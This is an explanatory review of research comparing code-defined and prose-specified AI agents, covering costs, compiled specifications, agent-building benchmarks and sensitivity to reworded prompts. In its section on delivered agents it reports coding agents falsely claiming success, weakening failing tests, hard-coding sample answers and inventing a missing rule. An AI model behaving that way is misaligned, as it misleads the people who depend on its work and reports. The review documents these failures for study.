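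The one-point gain on GSM-Symbolic is less certain than its p-value implies, because the test treats all 5,000 problems as independent, while a faulty program can fail many of the 50 versions of its template. In a separate analysis of 20 templates, the prompted agent scored slightly higher (99.7% against 99.1%). On GAIA, the program solved six fewer tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The program's calls to a model often failed on GAIA, mostly by timing out, so a more reliable set-up might narrow the gap.

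### The loss on WorkArena

The program's largest loss was on WorkArena L1, the basic office tasks, where it scored 22.5 points lower than the prompted agent. This result isn't in the paper's abstract. Peng Qi and colleagues describe the two systems as statistically indistinguishable on WorkArena because they count a difference as significant only if its p-value is below 0.01. At the more common threshold of 0.05, the program did significantly worse.

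With only 31 tasks, each attempted three times, neither label is very informative. A p-value of 0.041 is also less surprising when a paper tests seven benchmarks, because one result may fall below 0.05 by chance. But the pattern of failures suggests the loss is real. Of the program's 35 failed runs, 22 ended with the browser on a different page from the one the benchmark checks. In 14 of those, the program was ordering something from a catalogue and never reached the confirmation page with the request number. In the other eight, it navigated away from the page showing the chart or sorted list it was supposed to produce.

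The eight chart and list failures may partly reflect strict scoring, since the agent might have done the work before it left the page. The 14 orders look like ordinary failures, because the request number appeared in all 13 of the program's successful orders and in none of these. If the scorer had accepted the eight but not the 14, the program would have reached about 71%, still well below 84.9%.

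Peng Qi and colleagues suspect that the programs didn't check which page they ended on. A prompted agent sees the page after each action, so it has a chance to notice that an order is incomplete. A program checks only for problems its author anticipated, even when the author is a model. None of the 35 failures was an execution error, so no crash showed the designer that the program needed repair.

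### Giving the prompted agent the same experience

On τ²-bench, the designer wrote its customer-service program after reading transcripts of earlier tasks, which the standard prompted agent didn't have. To separate the effect of the transcripts from that of the program, Peng Qi and colleagues ran the telecom tasks with a prompted agent that had the same transcripts in its context.

| What the agent had | Average success |
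|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.603 |
| Ordinary prompt and past transcripts | 0.671 |
| Program written from past transcripts | 0.789 |

The transcripts raised the prompted agent's success by 6.8 points, a little over a third of the 18.6-point gap between the ordinary prompt and the program. Peng Qi and colleagues conclude that the form of the specification matters, because the same experience helped more when the designer turned it into a program. A prompted agent has to find the relevant lesson in the transcripts again in every conversation, whereas the designer of a program has to find it only once, when writing the code.

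The test doesn't quite isolate that effect, because both prompted agents ran on a different harness from the program. It would help to also test a prompted agent given a prose procedure that the designer wrote from the same transcripts. Long transcripts are a poor substitute for clear instructions, so the remaining 11.8 points may partly reflect the benefit of summarising past experience well, in any form.

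In another run, the designer also learned whether its attempts at each task had succeeded, and average success reached 0.943. This is an upper limit, since an agent in real use would rarely get such reliable feedback. Still, it suggests that many of the program's remaining failures occurred because the designer lacked information, not because the procedure could not be expressed in code.

### When a stored program saves money

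Writing a program costs money once, and each later use saves some. If G is the cost of writing it, r the cost of handling one task with a prompted agent, and e the cost of running the program on one task, the program pays for itself after G / (r − e) tasks. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses 9,600 tokens to write a program that then runs without a model, while a direct model call uses 552 tokens per transaction. The program breaks even after about 17 transactions, and across 1,000 transactions it uses 57 times fewer tokens.

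Peng Qi and colleagues found savings in three situations. On GSM-Symbolic, the system solved 92.6% of problems by changing the parameters of a stored program, which made it about seven times cheaper than the prompted agent. On tasks with a loop, one program processed many records, but its cost was competitive only when the loop covered more than about 10 records. On τ²-bench, the system reused one program for the whole set of conversations.

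A stored program lowers costs mainly when new values can be substituted into it directly. In the analysis of 20 GSM-Symbolic templates, the prompted agent cost about $0.14 per problem. The cost rose to $0.21 when the system had stored programs but still sent every problem through the designer, because the designer also had to read the old program. With direct substitution, the cost fell to about $0.01.

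The large cost ratios for τ²-bench leave out the cost of writing the program. Peng Qi and colleagues say that this cost is recovered after 1.44 passes through the telecom tasks and 2.36 passes through the airline tasks, which is about 164 and 118 conversations if a pass means one conversation per task. The published scores come from four passes. With the cost of writing the program included, the prompted agent would have cost about 2.4 times as much as the program over those passes in telecom and 1.5 times as much in airline, instead of 12.9 and 5.7 times. The larger ratios apply to a company that keeps using the program for a long time.

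For one-off tasks, the program costs more than the prompted agent. On WorkArena L1, where no task repeats or contains a loop, it cost about 2.4 times as much. Only about a fifth of the altered GAIA questions were solvable with a stored program, and the modest saving excludes $257.90 spent on the original questions from which those programs came. On the altered questions, the program was 1.33 times as fast as the prompted agent when only completed model calls were counted, but slower in total elapsed time, which includes running and testing programs.

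A program that makes no model calls can also be cheap to run but too inaccurate to be useful. Trooskens and colleagues tried to extract information from 5,680 invoices with varied layouts and poor scans. Fixed text patterns found 20.3% of the key fields, compared with 80.0% for a direct model call. A program that controlled the process but called a model to read each field also found 80.0%, and it beat the direct call on the individual lines of the invoices, 80.4% to 74.5%. Most of the team works at XY.AI Labs, a company that develops this kind of system, but the result is plausible because reading a messy invoice takes judgement that fixed patterns lack.

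*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes how Microsoft's Azure Networking group gradually moves work into code. An agent investigates each new kind of network incident. After at least 10 successful runs, if at least 90% of them used the same sequence of actions, the system can turn the procedure into fixed steps with a few narrow model calls. After another 50 successful runs, along with tests and a human review, it can remove the model entirely. Over eight months, the share of incidents handled without a model rose from zero to about 45%, and the agent cost per incident fell by more than 70%, while the number of incidents roughly doubled. The report covers one organisation and has no control group, so falling model prices or easier incidents may explain part of the saving. But it shows that the approach can work with tens of thousands of incidents a month, many of which presumably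 resemble earlier ones.

### The same mistake, many times over

A prompted agent with a 1% error rate will get about 10 of 1,000 refunds wrong, probably for different reasons. A refund program that counts 30 days from the order date instead of the delivery date will wrongly refuse every customer whose request falls between the two deadlines, until somebody notices the error.

The WorkArena tasks with loops show this pattern. Peng Qi and colleagues had both systems create or edit up to 100 records in one task. The program repeated the same mistakes on nearly every record. Between 87.5% and 100% of its wrong entries were in fields that it got wrong on at least 80% of the records that needed them. Its errors did not build up as the loop went on, whereas a model-directed agent's errors should, according to the compounding argument. With 30 records per task, the program still got more records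 right overall, 63.9% compared with 53.3% for the prompted agent.

When Peng Qi and colleagues removed the variant check, none of the records in the 30-record tasks was correct. One program ignored its input and submitted the same values for every record. It ran without crashing, so anyone who checked only whether it had finished would have thought it worked.

Repeated errors are at least easier to reproduce, and one correction fixes them all. Trooskens and colleagues found that all 16 failures in their 400 function-calling tasks appeared while the system was building and testing the program, before it would have gone into use. Catching failures this early depends on having correct answers to test against. In Malik's system, a firmware update once changed the format of a command's output, and a stored procedure could no longer read it. The failure was obvious, so the system automatically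 went back to a version that used a model, then returned to fixed code after a series of successful runs. A program that reads the new format without an error but takes the wrong number from it would be much harder to catch. Peng Qi and colleagues recommend testing stored programs on variants and also having people review them before using them for actions with serious consequences.

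## Can a plain-language specification be turned into a working code agent?

People can write a specification in plain language and have a coding agent turn it into a program before the system handles its first case, rather than having an agent write programs for itself as it works. When the procedure changes, they edit the specification and rebuild the program. Coding agents can do this when the specification is short and complete, but when given a realistic business brief, they usually produce a program that fails to meet many of its requirements.

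### Settling ambiguity before the run

The refund paragraph allows a refund only if the order "arrived within the last 30 days". If an order arrives in two parcels a week apart, a model that interprets the paragraph during the run has to choose which date counts, and it may choose differently for two customers. A coding agent makes that choice once, when it writes the line that calculates the date. It might not detect the ambiguity, but the shop can run a two-parcel order through the program, see the result and clarify the text.

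Trooskens and colleagues describe this as using the model as a compiler instead of an interpreter. Their system scans each new program for security flaws, checks its syntax, runs it on test data and compares the output with known answers. If a check fails, the model gets the error and tries again. However, their input is a structured configuration file, so somebody has already done part of the translation from prose.

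*Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo et al., 2026) describes a compiler that turns workflows written in ordinary text into programs. One workflow sends patients to a complex-care program if they have a high risk score or have recently needed acute care. A model reading the whole workflow could mistake the "or" for an "and", or rely on the doctor's request for a different program. The compiler splits the decision into steps and specifies what information each step reads and writes. The complex-care step receives only the risk score and the record of recent care, and the "or" becomes part of the compiled program's structure. A model still carries out each step from written instructions.

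On 488 problems from 11 workflows, the compiled versions had a solve rate 28 percentage points higher than the original text. Their consistency was also 56 points higher across repeated runs and 32 points higher across models. The compiler checks its translation by comparing small parts of the new workflow with the source and having a model walk through invented cases. A variant without these checks scored 16 points lower.

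In *COVENANT*, Jincheng Wang, Zheng and Wei (2026) compile written policies into a graph that a program follows node by node. They ran 120 cases with 25 combinations of agent and model, once with the policy in the prompt and once with the graph. The success rate was 43.2% with the prompt and 73.1% with the graph, and every combination improved. The graph version also checks each result and lets the agent retry, but this seems to explain little of the gain. In a smaller test, the graph raised success from 40.0% to 70.6% without the checks and to 74.1% with them, although the variants came from two versions of the software.

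Airline tasks were the exception, with success falling by 4 points. Like the refund program, the compiled airline workflow could handle only the cases written into it. It had no explicit way to repeat a cancellation for several bookings, and it left out some conditions for refusing a request or transferring the customer. In one task, the agent had to cancel every qualifying single-passenger booking, but the compiled version often stopped after the first. That task went from success to failure in 24 of the 25 combinations.

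### An agent that rebuilt itself

In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) turned a plain-language specification into a working coding agent. A language model wrote the 926-word specification, which covered the agent's command-line interface, its handling of errors and long conversations, and the loop in which it calls tools. Monperrus asked Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to implement the specification in a single Python file, and the resulting program worked without manual edits. He then gave the new agent the same specification and request, and it wrote a second working agent.

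Monperrus compares this to a compiler that can compile itself, a traditional milestone for a new programming language. The demonstration shows that a text short enough to read in five minutes can be enough to produce a working agent, and that the agent can do at least one real programming task. It is weaker evidence that the text contained everything the builder needed, because coding agents are a familiar kind of program and the model could probably fill gaps from its training. The new agent is also largely a loop around a model, and the model did most of the work of writing the second version.

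Monperrus checked both programs by hand against the specification. The article describes one successful sequence but gives no success rate and does not compare how well the two agents handle other tasks. Monperrus says that only recent models can do this and leaves open whether it scales to much longer specifications.

He also concludes that developers should maintain the specification rather than the code, since they can regenerate the code at any time. That works only if separate builds from the same text behave alike. In *AgentSWE*, Jiahao Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) repeated some builds under fixed conditions and found large differences. GPT-5.6 Sol added the same feature to a tutoring agent three times, scoring 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash built a bug-repairing agent three times and scored 0.0, 33.3 and 56.8. Rebuilding from an unchanged specification could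 therefore replace a good agent with a poor one.

### Agents built to order

AgentSWE tests whether coding agents can build the agent described in a written brief. The brief states the goal, how to start the finished agent, what it must produce, any constraints and the available resources, and it comes with a few sample cases. In *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a simulated business user starts with a broad request and gives detailed requirements only when asked. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) spreads the requirements across handbooks, transcripts, spreadsheets and recordings, and in some tasks a simulated client has the rest.

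| Study | What the coding agent has to build | Held-out test | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiahao Wang and colleagues | 10 new agents, 10 extensions of existing agents, 5 improvements to a working agent | Six new cases for each new agent or extension, graded by a model | 19.1 out of 100 for new agents, 31.6 for extensions |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Agents for 7 business tasks | 10 to 97 cases per task, graded by code, models or both | 59.1% |
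| Shi and colleagues | Customer-service agents for 53 tasks | Conversations with simulated customers | 23.9% |

The studies use different scoring rules, so their percentages aren't comparable. AgentSWE gives partial credit, but a case scores zero if the delivered agent doesn't start, runs out of time or produces no readable result. In AppSci-Bench, the coding agent builds each system three times, and only the lowest of the three scores counts for each test case. One unusable build therefore gives the whole task a score of zero.

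AgentSWE tested five models in OpenAI's Codex harness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored highest on building new agents, with 19.1, followed by DeepSeek-V4-Flash (15.1), GPT-5.6 Sol (13.7), GPT-5.5 (5.8) and the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (2.3). DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 tied on extensions. When the models had to improve an agent that already worked, none closed more than 5% of the gap to a perfect score on average.

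Claude Opus 5 scored highest on AppSci-Bench, with 59.1% in Claude Code and 55.7% in the researchers' harness. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.9% in that harness, Kimi K3 31.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 11.9%. GPT-5.5 scored 33.3% in Codex but 11.9% in the researchers' harness. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B scored zero.

The low scores partly reflect hard tasks. Srivastava and colleagues had two people attempt each of their seven tasks, with optional help from Claude Code. The participants averaged about 58%, compared with 54% for successful builds by Opus 4.8. The model's figure excludes failed builds, so it overstates the model's performance, but the comparison suggests that people would also find these briefs difficult. In τ^τ-Bench, agents that an expert built with a model's help passed 82.2% of the tests. The expert already knew all the facts that the coding agents had to find, so this score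 is an upper limit rather than a typical human result.

Most of the customer-service agents in τ^τ-Bench also lacked fixed control flow, so they were not code-defined in that sense. According to Shi and colleagues, 92% consisted of a single model calling tools in a loop, with the company's policy supplied as text. The coding agent had written a program, but the program left the model to interpret much of the policy at run time, so any ambiguity in the text remained.

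More structure sometimes helped. On a telecom task, a one-line hint to sort requests by intent and review tool calls raised the score from 31% to 67%. But in AgentSWE, a prescribed design lowered a slide-making agent's score from 29.6 to 7.4 (averages of three builds each) and made no real difference for a PDF-translating one. The benefit evidently depends on choosing a suitable design.

### How the delivered agents depart from the brief

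The coding agent often never learns what the customer wants. In AppSci-Bench, Opus 5 got 65% of the requirements from the business user, the most of any model, while people got 83%. In τ^τ-Bench, the client held 20 to 25 requirements in some tasks, but no coding agent asked more than four questions. One agent searched three times for a memo about a minimum funding amount, decided the gap was "inherent to the task" and submitted its work. The client would have given the figure, $2,500, if the agent had asked.

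In τ^τ-Bench, builds with at least four questions averaged 0.50 out of 1, compared with 0.16 for builds with none. Asking questions may not explain all of that difference, because in AppSci-Bench stronger models tended to both ask more questions and build better agents. Among similarly capable models, the link between asking questions and building better agents was much weaker.

A coding agent may not read all the written requirements it is given. Shi and colleagues gave some coding agents about 1,700 files of banking records, and each agent opened fewer than 80, relying mainly on keyword searches. Opus 5 averaged 5.9% across all the banking tasks and 55.9% on the airline tasks, where the policy contains 85 separate facts, compared with 2,969 for banking.

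Even with a complete brief, many coding agents built agents to handle the sample cases rather than everything in the brief. In AgentSWE, eleven attempts to build a new agent ended with scores of at least 90 on the samples, but the delivered agents averaged 9.9 on held-out cases. One had the answers to its two samples written into its code. In a separate test on two tasks, giving the coding agent two samples instead of none still raised the score by about 30 points, but four samples did no better than two.

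Other agents looked complete but didn't work. When Jiahao Wang and colleagues ran the new agents on held-out cases, 157 of 270 recorded runs failed a basic validity check, nearly always because of a crash or a timeout. A model's review of the code was a poor substitute for running it, because the review gave agents that scored zero almost the same code-quality scores as the rest. Excluding the weakest builder, the two groups averaged 44.2 and 45.8.

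The coding agents' reports were not reliable either. In six of 42 final reports on new agents, the coding agents claimed success that the run's records contradicted. The agents they delivered sometimes falsely claimed success too. One, an extension of a documentation tool, left four of its five required kinds of output empty in every held-out case, then declared the job complete.

The coding agents often wrote tests that were too easy to catch such errors. In AppSci-Bench, 65% of builds in the researchers' harness with self-testing reached a near-perfect score on their own tests, which had a median of 7.5 cases. In 13 Opus 4.8 builds examined more closely, the self-assigned score rose by an average of 16.9 points during development, while the held-out score rose by 3.2. In six τ^τ-Bench builds, the coding agent weakened a failing test instead of fixing the agent it was building. One coding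 agent couldn't find a document that the records mentioned, so it made up the missing rule and tested its build against it.

### Writing correct code without stating what is correct

Better tests need an independent statement of what counts as correct. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models can write one from a prose description. The models wrote formal specifications, which are logical conditions for valid inputs and correct outputs. A program called a verifier can prove that code meets such a specification, but the proof is of little use if the specification is wrong.

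For example, a program might need to find the position of the leftmost 20 in a sorted list. If the specification requires only that the chosen position contain a 20, the verifier could approve a program that wrongly returns the position of the second or third 20.

Agarwal and colleagues tested specifications for 581 programming contest problems, using the official test cases and inputs that contestants had designed to break one another's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 51.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%.

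GPT-5.3-Codex could often solve a problem that it failed to specify. It wrote a correct Python program for 153 of the 187 problems where its specification was wrong and each input had a single correct answer. Specifying is harder because a program needs to produce one correct answer for each valid input, while a specification must also reject invalid inputs and wrong answers. The models also had to write their specifications in Verus, a specialised system for verifying Rust programs. But a test of a delivered agent must also reject wrong answers, and a contest problem is probably much more precise than a typical company policy.

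The model caught only some of the errors when it reviewed its own specification. GPT-5.3-Codex approved 49 of the 191 specifications that failed at least one of the researchers' test cases.

### Training the procedure into a small model

Dennis and colleagues trained small models on conversations generated from their flowcharts, which is another way to settle ambiguity in advance. However, the procedure is then stored in the model's weights, so nobody can correct an individual line of it.

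On the Zoom support and insurance procedures, models with 8 billion parameters achieved 87% to 98% of the large model's average scores, depending on the criterion, when the large model had the flowchart in its prompt. The difference in failures was larger. The small model failed in 22 of 200 Zoom conversations, and the large model failed in one. On travel booking, the small Qwen model averaged 4.11 out of 5 for task success after training, slightly higher than under step-by-step control, but it failed in 11 conversations instead of nine.

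The saving was largest for insurance, where the cost was 1/462 of the prompt version's. For travel booking, Dennis and colleagues estimate 1/128, a drop from about 13 cents per conversation to a tenth of a cent. Most of the saving comes from running a small model on a rented processor, which they estimate is about 65 times cheaper per token. The rest comes from not sending the procedure with every call.

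This estimate assumes the processor stays busy with many conversations at once. At $2.50 an hour, renting it around the clock costs $60 a day, about as much as 580 Zoom conversations with the prompt version. A company with less traffic would save nothing unless it could share the processor or rent it only when needed. Generating the conversations and training the model costs another $50 to $80. Dennis and colleagues say the savings cover this within 500 conversations for every procedure, but by their figures, Zoom would take about 490 to 780.

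## How much do results change when the instructions are reworded?

Prompt sensitivity is the change in results when instructions are reworded without changing their meaning. If a coding agent builds a program from a specification, the wording matters only during the build. A prose agent's model interprets the specification again in every case, so an unlucky phrase could affect all of them. Recent measurements range from no detectable effect to the loss of half an agent's successes, with the largest losses among small models. Nearly all of these studies reword the user's request, not the agent's specification, and none appears to have tested whether prose agents or code-defined agents are more sensitive.

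### Four kinds of change

Studies of prompt sensitivity often combine changes that a developer would want to keep apart. The refund paragraph could change in four ways:

| Kind of change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Refund an order only if it arrived within the last 30 days." | "Do not refund an order that arrived more than 30 days ago." |
| Format or notation | A paragraph | A numbered list, pseudo-code or a flowchart |
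| Order or length | The manager rule near the end | The manager rule first, or after a page about the shop |
| Content | "If the refund is above $200" | "If the refund is $200 or more" |

The first three changes should leave every decision the same, while the fourth changes what happens to a refund of exactly $200. But rewording can easily change the content by accident. In the first row, the original sentence rules out a refund for a parcel that never arrived, and the new version doesn't cover that case, even though the two look equivalent. If an agent then treats lost parcels differently, it is responding to a change in the rule rather than being oversensitive to wording.

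An agent's sensitivity to the wording of users' requests is harder to avoid than its sensitivity to the wording of its instructions. A shop, for example, can test several versions of the instructions and keep the best one unchanged, but it can't choose how customers phrase their requests.

### Separating wording from chance

The simplest measure is the gap between the best and worst wording. Suppose a developer writes three versions of the refund paragraph and runs each four times on the same 100 requests. The table shows how many requests the agent handles correctly.

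| Wording | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 74 | 69 | 74 | 72 |
| B | 70 | 73 | 75 | 70 | 72 |
| C | 66 | 68 | 64 | 70 | 67 |

On average, the worst wording scores 5 points lower than the others. A developer who ran each wording only once could have found a gap of 11 points (run 3) or 4 points (run 4).

Comparing variances (squared standard deviations) separates the effect of wording from run-to-run variation. The three averages have a variance of 8.3. Runs of the same wording have a variance of about 6.2, which adds about 1.6 (6.2 / 4) to the variance of averages over four runs. Subtracting this leaves an estimated variance of about 6.7 due to wording, or a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The standard deviation across reruns is 2.5 points, so in this example a new wording adds about as much variation as running the agent again.

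The gap between the best and worst scores also grows with the number of wordings tested, even if wording has no effect. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents including GPT-6 Astra try to make existing programs faster, independent runs had a standard deviation of 2.5 to 4.4 points. With that much noise, five equally good wordings run once each would typically show a gap of 6 to 10 points, and twelve would show a gap of 8 to 14.

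Counting the tasks that switch between pass and fail after a rewording also picks up variation between runs. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two runs of a coding agent under identical conditions at temperature 0, and the outcome changed on 11.5% of 980 tasks. If a paraphrase changed the outcome on 12% of those tasks, that would not be evidence that the agent is sensitive to wording.

### Early results, and one procedure in three notations

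Interest in the problem grew from large effects found in older models. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Sclar and colleagues that formatting changes alone could move the accuracy of Llama 2 13B on standard benchmarks by up to 76 points, though that is a maximum and not a typical effect. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which labeling the answer options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four open models on a set of science questions.

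These tests used single questions, whereas *FlowBench* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested notation with agents that hold conversations and call tools. The researchers wrote procedures for 51 situations, such as searching for an apartment, as ordinary text. GPT-4 then converted each procedure into Python-style pseudo-code and into a flowchart in Mermaid, a text notation for diagrams, and people checked that the content still matched. GPT-4 also played the user, and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether the agent had met all the user's goals. The table gives the share of successful conversations when the agent knew which procedure applied.

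| Model | No procedure | Text | Pseudo-code | Flowchart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 41.7% | 43.2% | 42.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 31.9% | 41.5% | 37.8% | 40.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29.8% | 37.0% | 31.3% | 34.9% |

For GPT-4o, having a procedure mattered much more than its notation. Even if the experiment used all 536 conversations in the benchmark, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two formats would be about 6 points, treating the results as independent. All the differences between formats fall within that margin, although the weakest model's poor result with pseudo-code is close to its limit.

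The flowchart had a clearer advantage when the agent only had to choose the next action in a conversation that was correct up to that point. On a combined measure of missed and unnecessary tool calls, it led the next-best format by about 6 points with each model. When GPT-4o handled the entire conversation, the lead was only about 1 point. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the flowchart helps the model find its current position.

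In all three versions, the model reads the procedure and chooses every step itself, so the pseudo-code agent is not defined in code. These results don't show what happens when a program runs the procedure.

### When users phrase a request differently

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) reworded 20 requests for agents that book meetings and flights, handle support tickets and process orders. Code checked the final state of the calendar or database, so the phrasing of the agent's reply couldn't affect the score. Agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 96.9% of the time with the original requests and 88.1% at the stronger of two levels of rewording. GPT-4o agents succeeded 88.8% of the time at that level.

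The percentages for Gemini are consistent with 155 and 141 successes out of 160 attempts. Those attempts repeat the same 20 requests with two agent designs and two runs of each setting, and half include simulated tool failures, so they provide less independent evidence than 160 different requests would. The stronger level of rewording also added irrelevant details and had users correct themselves partway through, which makes the task harder in ways that a paraphrase doesn't. However, Gupta reports that the steepest drop came at the milder level, which used only synonyms, different date formats and reordered conditions.

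In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on the 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They ran every task five times unchanged. GPT-4o then reworded each task five ways, using typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments to imitate hurried users. Sensitivity to the rewording varied substantially between models, and the newest models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) generally did modestly better. But most models coped well with changes to their tools' format, such as a parameter called `reservationId` instead of `reservation_id`.

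Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing the success rate on the reworded tasks by the rate on the original tasks. They cap the result at 1, which hides gains, so a model whose scores merely fluctuate would average slightly below 1. Some rewordings also changed the task. For example, a question about the population of the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower became one about the population of Paris, which saves the agent two steps of reasoning.

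Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) report the largest drops in success rate, in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*. They reworded each of 226 instructions from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, in 29 ways. Models with 1.5 to 24 billion parameters lost between 21% and 52% of their original success rate. The 24-billion-parameter Mistral model fell from 80.7% to 63.8%, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on ALFWorld's fixed sentence patterns fell from 95.8% to 61.8%.

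Most of this loss came from synonyms for objects. Changing "put a book in the sidetable" to "could you put a book in the sidetable?" did little harm, but when the instruction was to put "a novel" in "the end table", the trained models usually succeeded less than 20% of the time. The models could interpret most of the synonyms, since the 7-billion-parameter ones matched nearly 80% of them to the right object when given a complete list. During the task, however, trained agents with the target in view took it over 90% of the time when the instruction used its usual name, but only 20% to 56% of the time when it used a synonym. Without a complete list, an agent that sees a "book" can't rule out that there is a "novel" somewhere it hasn't looked.

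Kim and colleagues added a small program that replaces the user's word with the closest label the agent has seen, once a better match seems unlikely to turn up. This raised the Qwen model's success rate from 61.8% to 77.4% without retraining. The developer of a prose agent can apply the same idea by hand. If the refund instructions mention "clearance items" but the order database has a field called `final_sale`, using the database's term in the instructions removes one possible source of error. Large models probably need this less, but it takes little effort.

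Current models can also be sensitive to rewording when a task has many acceptable answers. Jack and colleagues gave gpt-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool and asked them to recommend products. They measured how similar two lists were by dividing the number of brands on both by the number on either. Two lists of ten brands that share seven would score 7/13, or 0.54.

| What changed | Average overlap |
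|---|---|
| Nothing (the same question again) | 0.50–0.61 |
| Surface wording, such as "top CRM" for "best CRM" | 0.29 |
| An added condition, such as a region or a type of customer | 0.14 |

CRM is software for managing customer relationships. In lists of ten, the first row corresponds to about seven shared brands and the second to between four and five. More reasoning effort made no meaningful difference. Jack and colleagues suggest the search step as a likely cause of the variation, since a small change in wording can bring up different pages and lead to different recommendations.

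The rerun figure comes from a separate set of 50 questions, so part of the gap may reflect the choice of questions. A list of brands can also change without getting worse. All four authors work at one company, Unusual, and the paper criticises commercial tools that track a brand's visibility with fixed questions. Still, rewording could have the same effect on any agent that searches with words taken from its instructions.

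### When a builder rewords the agent's own instructions

There is much less evidence on the text a builder controls. *Read and Ignore* (2026) studies agents that direct their own work in simulated public-service settings. An 80-run pilot tested two models with two rewordings of each of two prompts. The main behaviors, such as producing documents and spending most of the time exploring, recurred with every wording. But one model's "boundary probing" fell from 2.7–3.7 turns per run to 0.1 or fewer, an effect of wording that a developer who checked only the main behaviors would have missed.

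*PersistBench* (2026), which tests when models should disregard stored memories, found no systematic difference in results between three system prompts modeled on those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The prompts differed more than paraphrases would, so the result is reassuring, but the test used only 50 samples and no agents. On one measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast failed every time with all three prompts, so that measure couldn't have detected a worse prompt for those models.

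Tool descriptions are instructions too, because the model relies on them to decide which tool to use. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) reports that some edits to a tool's description alone made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use the tool up to ten times as often. The edits were allowed to change the description's meaning, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of paraphrasing. *A Single Rewrite Suffices* (2026) found that, in a production system, one rewrite by a language model achieved most of the available improvement in choosing the right skill. Developers may therefore not need a long search for the ideal wording, at least for this kind of text.

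*RAG-Stress* (2026) most directly compares rewording an instruction with changing its content. Models answered questions with the help of supplied documents, and a clause in the prompt set either a soft or a strict policy on using those documents. Switching from soft to strict moved the main measure by 7.8 to 11.6 points. Paraphrasing both clauses changed that gap by no more than 1.6 points, and all of those changes could be due to chance. The test covered only single questions, but the models responded far more to the policy itself than to its wording.

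Agents also respond to small changes in the content of their instructions. *The Troy Moment* (2026) tested agents on impossible tasks under two sets of instructions. Both sets allowed the same seven actions, including stopping and escalating to a person, but only one included a sentence telling agents to stop if the tests were logically flawed. The other didn't specify what to do. The model Fable usually escalated and then stopped when the sentence was absent, but more often stopped without escalating when it was present. A team that wants staff to hear about flawed cases could get fewer reports after adding a sentence like this, and might not notice.

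None of these studies isolates the effect of instruction order or length. Gupta reordered conditions but made other changes at the same time, and the longer telecom policy that Barres and colleagues tested also described the workflow in more detail.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua and colleagues argue that rigid scoring creates much of the reported sensitivity to wording. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve wordings of each prompt. Multiple-choice questions are often scored by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the options, not by checking a written answer. With this method, Gemma 2's accuracy on the science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemini 2.0 Flash graded written answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

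Scoring software that recognises equivalent expressions can also solve the problem, without a judge model. On a mathematics benchmark where the ordinary software already did this, sensitivity to rewording was low with both scoring methods.

Human annotators also checked 50 questions from each benchmark. For 73% of the questions, the answers to the twelve wordings were either all correct or all incorrect. For the other 27%, at least one wording changed whether the answer was correct, even though average accuracy was nearly constant. Some of those changes might also have occurred in reruns, which the study didn't include. Even when the average is stable, a customer who asks a question once may get a wrong answer that another wording would have avoided.

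The argument applies to some agent benchmarks more than others. GAIA requires an exact match with a short answer after some normalisation, so a casually worded question could lead an agent to give a correct answer in the wrong format. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta checks a database, so a missing booking counts as a failure however the agent describes it. Rigid scoring of replies therefore can't explain the drop there, or why Kim and colleagues' agents didn't move the right object.

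### Code-defined agents still contain prompts

Code limits what a reworded prompt can affect. In the refund program, rewording the question to the model can change only the two fields it fills in. The model might extract the wrong order number, but no wording can make the program refund an order that arrived 31 days ago. The refund graph is more exposed because it has six prompts, and the model's answers to three of them determine the next step.

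Code can also handle variation in wording less well than a model. The Eligibility node accepts only ELIGIBLE or REFUSE. If a new wording leads the model to answer "This order qualifies", the graph has no matching edge, though any reader would understand the answer. Hua and colleagues criticise this rigid matching, but here it changes the agent's route as well as its score.

In the project-management experiment by Zhang and colleagues, new phrasings of the user's requests lowered success only when a program instructed the agent or blocked its actions. Rotating the simulated user's three standard phrasings of each step made no difference. Nearly all the errors came from one group of new phrasings, in which "place the main equipment order" became a request for "the major equipment acquisition". The component that matches requests to steps matched this to a neighboring equipment step, so the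 program either reported to the agent that the work was already done or blocked the agent's action.

A developer who saw the error could fix that phrase in minutes. But the main model had interpreted the phrase correctly from the conversation, so the added control created a sensitivity to wording that the simpler agent didn't have.

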